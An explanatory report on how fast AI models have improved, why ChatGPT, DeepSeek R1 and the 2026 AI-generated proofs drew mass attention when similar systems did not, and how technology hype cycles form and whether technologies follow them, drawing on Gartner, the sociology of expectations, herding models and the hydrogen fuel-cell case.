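*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. If AI assistance had caused a separate acceleration, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

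This is a strong objection to treating Anthropic's pace as the whole field's, and the lower figure for all developers supports it. But the objection does not rule out a smaller acceleration, since 1.4 is more than 1, and AI assistance could have replaced other sources of progress that were running out.

Anthropic's data may also contain a one-off jump. In 2026 it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier ones. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast fits quite well. METR had considered and rejected a jump with no change in growth. With so few models, the size of the jump and the new growth rate are hard to separate, but the evidence for some change in Anthropic's growth rate is fairly good.

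### A sharp turn in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to reason or follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

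These numbers look small because the loss is logarithmic. A fall of 0.022 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment rises by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by 17%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models improved a great deal in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the loss barely changed. Most of the progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. Jared Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve in December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

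The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss turned sharply but broader measures did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in an index of its own. METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Part of the turn could also come from the measurement, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments, which affects the loss per fragment.

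It is also unclear whether the faster fall in loss will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. That would be a one-off catch-up, but if spread over several models it would look like a change in growth rate until it ended. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The fall had not slowed by November, judging by the company's chart, which includes an unreleased model with a still lower loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the chart does not show how much computing power each model used, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found better methods or just trained much larger models.

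## Why did ChatGPT become a public event when earlier models did not?

Language models improved fairly smoothly in the early 2020s, but public interest in them surged after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web. Most of the technology behind it had already been on sale for months.

### What OpenAI already had

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in 2020. Developers used it through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and get text back. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, roughly the length of 50,000 novels, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Developers at first had to join a waiting list, but OpenAI removed it for supported countries in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). So for a year before ChatGPT, a member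 of the public in one of those countries could have opened an account and typed questions to GPT-3 on a web page.

GPT-3's answers were often disappointing because it had learned to continue text, not to help users. When OpenAI's researchers asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote similar requests instead of an answer, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers had tried in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

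- The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
- The contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score.
- The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

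The reward model learns scores that fit this rule:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Chess ratings use the same kind of formula. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, equivalent to a gap of about 300 Elo points between chess players. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. In tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had not helped train InstructGPT preferred it about as often as those who had.

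This extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes it as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT became the standard model on the API in January 2022, after a year of testing with customers. It was much more useful than GPT-3, but few people outside the industry heard about it.

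### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT's training followed the same steps with slightly different data. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its main training in early 2022.

The conversational data did change the answers. OpenAI published a comparison in which a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come.

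ChatGPT's makers did not consider it much more capable than earlier models. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models' scores on standard tests did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

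The form of the product changed more. ChatGPT was free, worked in an ordinary web browser and could use earlier messages in the conversation. This last feature makes the same model much more useful, because the user can ask it to fix a bad answer. Suppose the first answer is satisfactory 60% of the time, and each follow-up has the same chance of fixing a bad one. Within two follow-ups, the user has a satisfactory answer 94% of the time.

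At about the same time as ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both releases. Only developers took much notice of text-davinci-003, which they had to pay to use through the API. This is good evidence that raw capability was not the main cause of ChatGPT's success. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the price, the web page or the conversation, because ChatGPT changed all three at once.

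### What its makers expected

OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "low-key research preview". Employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023).

People at OpenAI had reasons for low expectations. Schulman told Berkeley News that the company had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, so nobody there was very excited about a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it "basically liked it", but none raved about it. According to an episode of OpenAI's podcast (OpenAI, 2025), the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions shortly before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The night before the launch, staff were still debating whether to release it.

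One of the podcast's speakers recalled wondering on ChatGPT's first day whether the usage dashboard was broken. On the third day he thought it was going viral but would soon fade. Several weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at their Christmas party that interest would die down.

These are recollections, and a story of accidental success makes a company look good. But they fit with the betting pool and the frequent breakdowns of a website that nobody had prepared for heavy use. The people who knew most about what the model could do badly underestimated how many people would use it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested to Heaven that the team had worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders would find them.

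Schulman later gave Berkeley News three explanations: ChatGPT was easier to use than models of similar quality, it may have just passed a threshold in how rarely it made things up, and people learned what to do with it by watching each other. The third also helps explain the lukewarm tests. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* reports that early testers had not known what to ask. After the launch, thousands of screenshots on Twitter gave new users ideas.

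### How many people used it?

Almost every account of ChatGPT includes two early user figures. The first, a million users within five days, comes from the company itself, in a tweet by Altman. The second, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate from a report by the bank UBS, which used data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) cited the UBS estimate.

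The headline's claim of a record was wrong. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced it to a UBS analyst who had said only, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace". The mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are easier to gain than active users, though, and the game had months of publicity before its release, whereas Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it launched.

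ChatGPT had almost a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), which cites The Information. By December OpenAI was claiming more than 1.2 billion, DoNews reports in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. More than 100 million of them, or about one in twelve, pay.

All the 2026 figures come from OpenAI or from reports about its internal numbers, but polls provide a partial check. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports an Epoch AI poll in which about 35% of registered American voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's share is large enough to make OpenAI's figures at least plausible.

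### How much did attention change?

Google publishes the relative popularity of search terms but not the number of searches. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) therefore compared ChatGPT with familiar subjects, including the singer Taylor Swift. *ChatGPT & Taylor Swift* (Tunguz, April 2023) found that ChatGPT had attracted more searches than Swift in each of 14 weeks. Two years later, ChatGPT overtook YouTube in worldwide searches, according to the marketing firm Ahrefs. Later search figures are a weaker measure of curiosity, because many people search for a website's name just to open it.

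In November 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and 52% in August 2023. Most of the increase therefore came in the months that followed the launch, as ChatGPT stayed in the news and rival products came onto the market.

Awareness spread faster than use. In March 2023, Pew found that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it. That 14% is about 36 million people, which is consistent with the estimate of 100 million users worldwide.

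### Galactica, LaMDA and DALL·E

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopaedias. Like ChatGPT, it had a free public demonstration on the web. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Scientists quickly got it to invent references and write a confident history of bears in space, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

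ChatGPT also invented facts, and Schulman told Heaven that this had been the team's biggest concern before the launch. Part of the difference was in the models, since Galactica lacked the human-feedback training that made InstructGPT more reliable. But Meta had also promised more by presenting Galactica as a scientific tool, where a false reference is much more serious than in a "research preview" like ChatGPT. Agarwal made a similar point about Google and Microsoft, which got into trouble over single errors by their chatbots because people expected the chatbots to work as search engines.

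Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT. In June 2022 it made headlines around the world when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said it was sentient. Readers could see his transcripts but could not question LaMDA themselves, so the argument was more about Lemoine's judgement than about what the chatbot could do. DeepMind had also announced a chatbot that the public could not use, Sparrow, which was trained using human feedback and could look up current information, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

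Google's chatbots are an imperfect comparison because they had different strengths. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman, describes them as built around personas and used for fun, not for practical work such as rewriting code. If Google had released LaMDA to the public, it might have been popular only as entertainment.

OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, was easy to try, and its pictures were even easier to judge and share than ChatGPT's answers. It began with 200 testers in March 2022 and had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). By 3 November it had more than 3 million (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). ChatGPT probably passed that number within weeks of its release. One likely reason is that most people write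 something every day but seldom need a picture.

### DeepSeek's two releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. Specialists were impressed, but most newspapers and investors took little notice. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3's base model to reason in writing. A week later DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

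Much of the alarm concerned a training cost that had been public for a month. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the final training run at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Investors worried that if a good model cost so little, AI companies would need fewer chips. The $5.6 million left out staff, earlier experiments, the cost of buying the chips and R1's extra training.

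Information and attention are easier to separate in this case than in ChatGPT's, because the cost estimate didn't change between December and January, though several other things did. R1 was much better at mathematics, scoring about 80% on a hard American school competition where V3 had scored 39%. It was free and showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI offered its comparable model only to subscribers and kept most of the reasoning hidden. V3 had come out the day after Christmas, whereas R1 arrived in the week when President Trump took office and OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, which gave journalists an obvious story about whether America was wasting its money.

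### The mathematicians' autumn

In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians and computer scientists had a similar experience in their own professions. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. More results followed in October, and Scott Aaronson titled a blog post about them *The Mathocalypse*. According to the post, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said OpenAI's proof of it used a completely new construction.

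Researchers were amazed, but they also improved on OpenAI's results and argued over credit. When OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard some problems are, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. A panel of five experts accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory but complained that the company had not properly credited the human work behind it.

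A public event doesn't always require a product that people can try. Mathematicians couldn't rerun 10,000 agents themselves, but they could examine the proofs, and a computer had checked the main ones line by line. They also knew how long people had failed to solve these problems. A layperson could read that a famous problem had been solved but couldn't judge the proof. These accounts come from a few prominent researchers, so they don't show how most mathematicians reacted.

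### Which conditions recur?

Four conditions come up repeatedly: people can try the technology, they can easily judge the result, they can easily share it, and the technology fits a story already in the news. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | Free to try | Easy to judge | Easy to share | Existing news story | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the API | Limited | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly from developers |
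| LaMDA | No | No | Yes | No | News about one engineer's claim |
| DALL·E 2 | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes | No | 3 million users |
| Galactica | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ridicule and withdrawal |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rapid mass adoption |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly from specialists |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mass downloads and a market fall |
| Proofs of autumn 2026 | No | For specialists | Yes | Partly | Upheaval in two professions |

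ChatGPT, Galactica and DeepSeek V3 have the same entries but were received very differently, so the first three conditions are not enough to cause a public event. The fourth isn't necessary, since ChatGPT became one without being tied to a news story. The strongest pattern is that the public adopted only products it could try, but this is close to a truism. Usefulness and the makers' promises also mattered, but they are harder to reduce to a yes or no.

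Eight cases would be too few to separate four causes even if each were clear-cut. People also remember most of these cases because they caused a stir, and nobody keeps a list of good, free chatbots that the public ignored.

Luck may also have played a large part, because people copied each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by letting more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned some participants to eight separate groups and showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the same song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. ChatGPT launched only once, so nobody can tell how often a chatbot of the same quality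 would have been a hit.

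## How does a hype cycle form?

The hype cycle began as advice for managers of corporate computer departments. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Fosdick (1992) drew one curve for how useful a technology was to such a department and another for how much publicity it received, judged by trade-press articles, conferences and advertisements. The publicity peaked well before the technology became useful.

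Howard Fosdick, a consultant, admitted that he had no measurements to support the curves, but he gave examples. One was DB2, a database program that IBM announced in 1983 and released in 1985. By Fosdick's account, it became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990. Most of the publicity came between 1983 and 1985. By the time 6,000 sites relied on DB2, speakers at database conferences were mostly discussing other topics.

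Jackie Fenn published *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle* in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner. The names of the cycle's stages were inspired by *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's story of a traveller who passes through places such as the Slough of Despond. According to the blockchain critic David Gerard, Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph and his phrase "hype phase". Fosdick complains that Gartner often failed to credit him, though Linden and Fenn acknowledged in 2003 that he and others had noticed that hype comes before maturity. Fosdick kept publicity and usefulness separate, while Fenn drew a single line that falls and then recovers.

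Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino later explained that line as the sum of two curves, a bell-shaped curve of early enthusiasm and disappointment and an S-curve of the technology's performance. The sum has a hump where enthusiasm peaks, a dip after it fades, and a second rise once the technology works. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*, identify the same two ideas behind the chart.

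This explains the shape, but enthusiasm and performance have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. Linden and Fenn explain that Gartner's analysts place a technology on the first part of the line mainly by the hype around it, and on the later part more by its maturity, so the line measures different things at its two ends. The final position is a judgement that dozens of analysts may argue over.

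### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists were working on an explanation at about the same time. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a researcher suggests that a new sensor could lead to a cheap blood test. A funding agency pays for three years of work on condition that the researcher delivers a prototype. The researcher chose to make the promise but now has to keep it. If the prototype works, the researcher gets more money and is encouraged to make a larger promise. If it fails, the researcher has to revise the promise or lose the funding. Harro van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip described this as a cycle because each result leads to a new round of promises.

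The mechanism can produce real progress. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law by far the most successful example of managing expectations. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. By the 1990s chip companies were publishing joint roadmaps based on such predictions, setting out what lenses, resists and other equipment would have to do by which year. A supplier that planned for slower progress risked losing its customers, which helped make the prediction come true. The American fusion plan of 1976 also had dates and milestones, but they didn't bind anyone because Congress never committed the money.

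Expectations also help people at different organizations coordinate. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) call expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future". A company has little reason to build hydrogen filling stations, and a carmaker has little reason to sell hydrogen cars, unless each expects the other's product. A shared belief that hydrogen is coming allows both to start.

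*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reviews research on how such beliefs spread. It cites the sociologist Kornelia Konrad, who found that a widely shared expectation becomes a social fact that people take for granted. A firm then has to respond to the expectation even if its own engineers doubt it. Expectations also matter more when a technology is young, because there are few ways to measure how well it works.

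### Confidence at a distance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people closest to a technology are often not the most confident in it. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed people involved in nuclear missile guidance. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures trusted them more. Outsiders who favoured other weapons strongly doubted the figures. MacKenzie called the middle group's low level of doubt the "certainty trough".

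This could contribute to hype, because investors and journalists usually hear about a technology from executives and programme managers, who are often in that middle group. The OpenAI staff who knew ChatGPT's faults best expected little interest in it, which fits the pattern. But MacKenzie's curve was a rough sketch based on interviews, and specialists can be overconfident too. Fosdick knew programmers who thought whatever they were working on would "blow everything else away".

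### Incentives to exaggerate

Researchers compete for grants and journal space. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts between 1974 and 2014*, counted words such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented" in the abstracts of biomedical papers. The share of abstracts with at least one of 25 positive words rose from 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. The share with negative words rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. Fashions in writing may explain part of the increase, but research is unlikely to have become almost nine times as novel.

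Universities then promote the research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
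|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release, which scientists normally approve before the university sends it out. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and journalists may be equally tempted to exaggerate the same findings. It also covers health research rather than technology. Surprisingly, exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage, so press officers may gain very little by exaggerating.

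Journalists have their own reasons to prefer the new to the useful. Fosdick points out that a threat to readers' jobs makes a better headline than advice about a database they already use. He says he had a similar motive as an industry analyst, because he could charge good money for a talk on the latest trends but not for one on DB2, even though thousands of people would have found the DB2 talk more useful.

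Firms gain from associating themselves with whatever is fashionable. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. Conversely, according to Fosdick, many good products failed because they did not match the buzzwords of the day.

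Investors can profit from hype without believing it, provided they sell in time. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that hedge funds held an unusually large share of technology stocks during the boom of the late 1990s and often reduced their holdings in a particular stock before its price fell. These sophisticated investors helped to keep prices high for a while instead of correcting them. People who have invested also have a reason to talk up the technology. Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* makes this point about AI, where the huge sums invested both require hype and increase it.

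### Herding

Expectations can rise too high even if everyone is honest and careful. Herding, which means copying other people's choices instead of relying on one's own information, is sometimes sensible.

Suppose investors decide one at a time whether to back a new technology. Each has studied it and reached a verdict that has a 60% chance of being right. They can see what earlier investors chose but not what those investors had learned. The first two follow their own verdicts. If both invest, the third should invest even if his own verdict was negative, because two favourable verdicts outweigh one unfavourable one. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have invested either way, so she also invests whatever her own verdict, as does everyone after her.

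The first two investors are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two investors start again. The chance that the crowd ends up making the wrong choice is therefore

16 ÷ (16 + 36) = 31%

If 101 investors each voted according to their own judgment, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. When they copy each other instead, most of what they know individually stays hidden.

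The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch analysed this process in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory by asking students to guess, one after another, which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

A cascade can involve thousands of people but depend on information from only two of them, so a little public news can reverse it. This may partly explain why shares in quantum computing companies fell so far in January 2025 after a few remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. Unlike the investors in the example, real investors can talk to each other, wait, and see prices change with demand. They also have careers to protect, and John Maynard Keynes observed in the 1930s that a money manager's reputation suffers less from failing along with everyone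 else than from succeeding in an unconventional way.

### A toy model

A short formula shows how copying and experience could together produce a hype cycle. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the pattern clear, and it is not based on data. Let E(t) be expectations in year t and P(t) the technology's actual performance, measured on the same scale:

E(t+1) = E(t) + 0.8[E(t) − E(t−1)] − 0.2[E(t) − P(t)]

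The term with 0.8 represents herding and publicity, which tend to keep expectations moving in the same direction as last year. The term with 0.2 represents experience, which pulls expectations part of the way towards what the technology can do. Performance improves by one unit a year, so P(t) = t. Expectations start at 0, and an exciting demonstration lifts them to 5 in year 1.

For year 2, the earlier rise of 5 adds 4. Expectations are also 4 above performance, which subtracts 0.8, so the result is 5 + 4 − 0.8 = 8.2. Repeating the calculation gives:

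| Year | Performance | Expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.4 |
| 14 | 14 | 13.7 |

The technology improves by the same amount every year, but expectations peak at about 9.5 in year 3, when performance is only 3. They drop below performance in year 7 and reach their lowest point, about 4.3, in year 8, when performance is 8. Expectations keep falling after they drop below performance because people copy each other's pessimism as readily as each other's enthusiasm.

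The peak depends mostly on copying. Lowering the number for copying from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the peak to 5.7. The recovery depends on the assumption that performance keeps rising. If performance stopped at 3, expectations would eventually settle at 3, far below the peak. The formula also assumes the first burst of excitement and doesn't explain it. It shows that a hype cycle can happen without any setback in the technology, but we would need data to tell whether real technologies usually follow one.

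### Hydrogen fuel cells

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to produce electricity and water. A car powered by one can refuel in minutes, and its only exhaust gas is water vapour. American spacecraft used fuel cells in the 1960s, but the cells were far too expensive for cars.

Expectations for fuel-cell cars rose sharply in the late 1990s. In 1997 the carmaker Daimler-Benz invested in Ballard, a Canadian fuel-cell maker, and planned to produce as many as 100,000 of the cars a year by 2005. Ford soon joined them. Ballard's share price peaked in early 2000 and lost more than 90% of its value by the end of 2002, but political interest was still growing. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research and said that a child born that day might one day drive a hydrogen car.

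The carmakers' promises about fuel cells also became requirements. California had ordered carmakers to sell a growing share of cars without exhaust emissions, which at first meant battery cars. The carmakers had presented fuel cells as the better long-term technology, and in 2003 the state let the large manufacturers meet part of their obligation by producing about 250 fuel-cell cars between them by 2008.

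Only a few months after Bush's speech, Linden and Fenn listed fuel cells among "long-fuse" technologies, which may take one or two decades to mature, because hydrogen needed its own distribution network. They were right that distribution would be an obstacle. In 2005 carmakers had only small test fleets, and few drivers could have found anywhere to refuel. Shi and Herniman write that disappointing results, the fortunes of rival technologies and swings in financial markets can turn expectations around, and fuel cells suffered from all three. Lithium batteries improved quickly, and by 2009 governments and carmakers were turning to battery cars. That year the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, proposed cutting most of the funding for fuel-cell cars, but Congress restored it.

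The technology kept improving throughout. The US Department of Energy estimated that a car's fuel-cell system would cost $275 per kilowatt in 2002 and $51 in 2010. For an 80-kilowatt system, the estimate fell from $22,000 to about $4,100. Expectations and performance therefore moved in opposite directions for several years, as they do in the toy model. However, the estimates assume a factory that makes 500,000 systems a year. Nobody had built one, and fuel-cell cars remained expensive.

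Toyota began selling a fuel-cell car, the Mirai, in Japan in December 2014. By the end of 2022, there were about 72,000 fuel-cell vehicles in the world and about 18 million battery-electric cars. Fuel cells had become much better since excitement about them peaked, but so had their main rival, battery-electric cars, which could charge from the existing electricity network.

### What hype pays for and what it costs

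Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, used the hydrogen case to examine how hype helps and harms the people developing a technology. High expectations brought hydrogen developers money and partners, and some of that support outlasted the excitement. Germany set up a ten-year programme for hydrogen and fuel cells in 2007, worth about €1.4 billion, half of it from industry. The European Union started a joint programme with companies in 2008. Both programmes kept engineers working on fuel cells after attention had moved to batteries.

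Some scholars argue that hype is more than noise. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can demonstrate its value but the work still needs funding. In *Hype Not Noise*, Pollock and Williams suggest that hype has become part of the infrastructure of the digital economy. Gartner's clients, for example, pay to learn which promises to take seriously, so analysts earn money from hype.

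Fosdick gives an early example of useful hype. In the early 1980s, magazines kept announcing the "Year of UNIX", although the operating system was not yet suitable for business. The publicity encouraged suppliers to improve UNIX's security and write the missing database and administration software, and by the late 1980s businesses could use it. Suppliers might have done this anyway, but probably later, because customers asking about UNIX gave them more reason to do it.

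Better evidence comes from venture capital. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared start-ups first funded in hot markets with those first funded in quieter times. Those from hot markets were more likely to fail. But the ones that reached the stock market were worth more at that point, and they produced more patents, which later inventors cited more often. This suggests that investors in a boom fund riskier experiments, some of which turn out very well. The study doesn't show whether the successes are worth more than the losses on the failures.

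Buyers bear some of those losses. Fosdick describes a manufacturer that correctly predicted in the early 1980s that companies would spread their computing across many smaller machines. But it invested heavily in one fashionable model, the IBM 8100, and by the end of the decade had to make an expensive switch to UNIX.

Hype can also take money and skilled people away from less fashionable work. If carmakers had put their fuel-cell budgets into batteries in 1997, electric cars might have become practical sooner. Nobody can measure that loss, so it is easy to overlook when counting the benefits of hype. When expectations collapse, funders may also abandon sound projects along with the weak ones, as Chu's critics thought he was doing with fuel cells.

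Promoters of a failing product can use Gartner's chart to argue that recovery is coming. Gerard has often seen people make this argument for blockchain. He objects that there is no evidence for a recovery at the bottom of the trough, and that most new technologies fail.

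## Do technologies really follow the hype cycle?

To test Gartner's claim that most technologies follow the hype cycle, several researchers have compared its charts with news coverage, search data and what later happened to the technologies.

### Tests of the charts

Steinert and Leifer examined how Gartner's analysts had treated 46 technologies in the firm's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and plants that turn coal into gas before burning it, they compared Gartner's results with the number of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and advised the firm to calculate each technology's position with a mathematical model instead of relying on its analysts' judgement. Three technologies are too few to show how common the cycle is, but the comparison exposed problems with the way Gartner places technologies on it.

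Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. The pattern should have been easiest to find there, because Gartner's analysts put the technologies on the curve themselves. Dedehayir and Steinert suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

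Hype also takes different shapes in different fields. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that the patterns "vary a lot". They also found that some fields cope with disappointment better than others, depending on how expectations at different levels affect each other. For example, people can lose faith in one project but still believe in the field.

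Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, made the broadest check in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He reviewed all of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then followed the curve more or less as expected. More than 50 appeared on one chart and never again. Most of the important technologies of those years were not on the charts in their early stages. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

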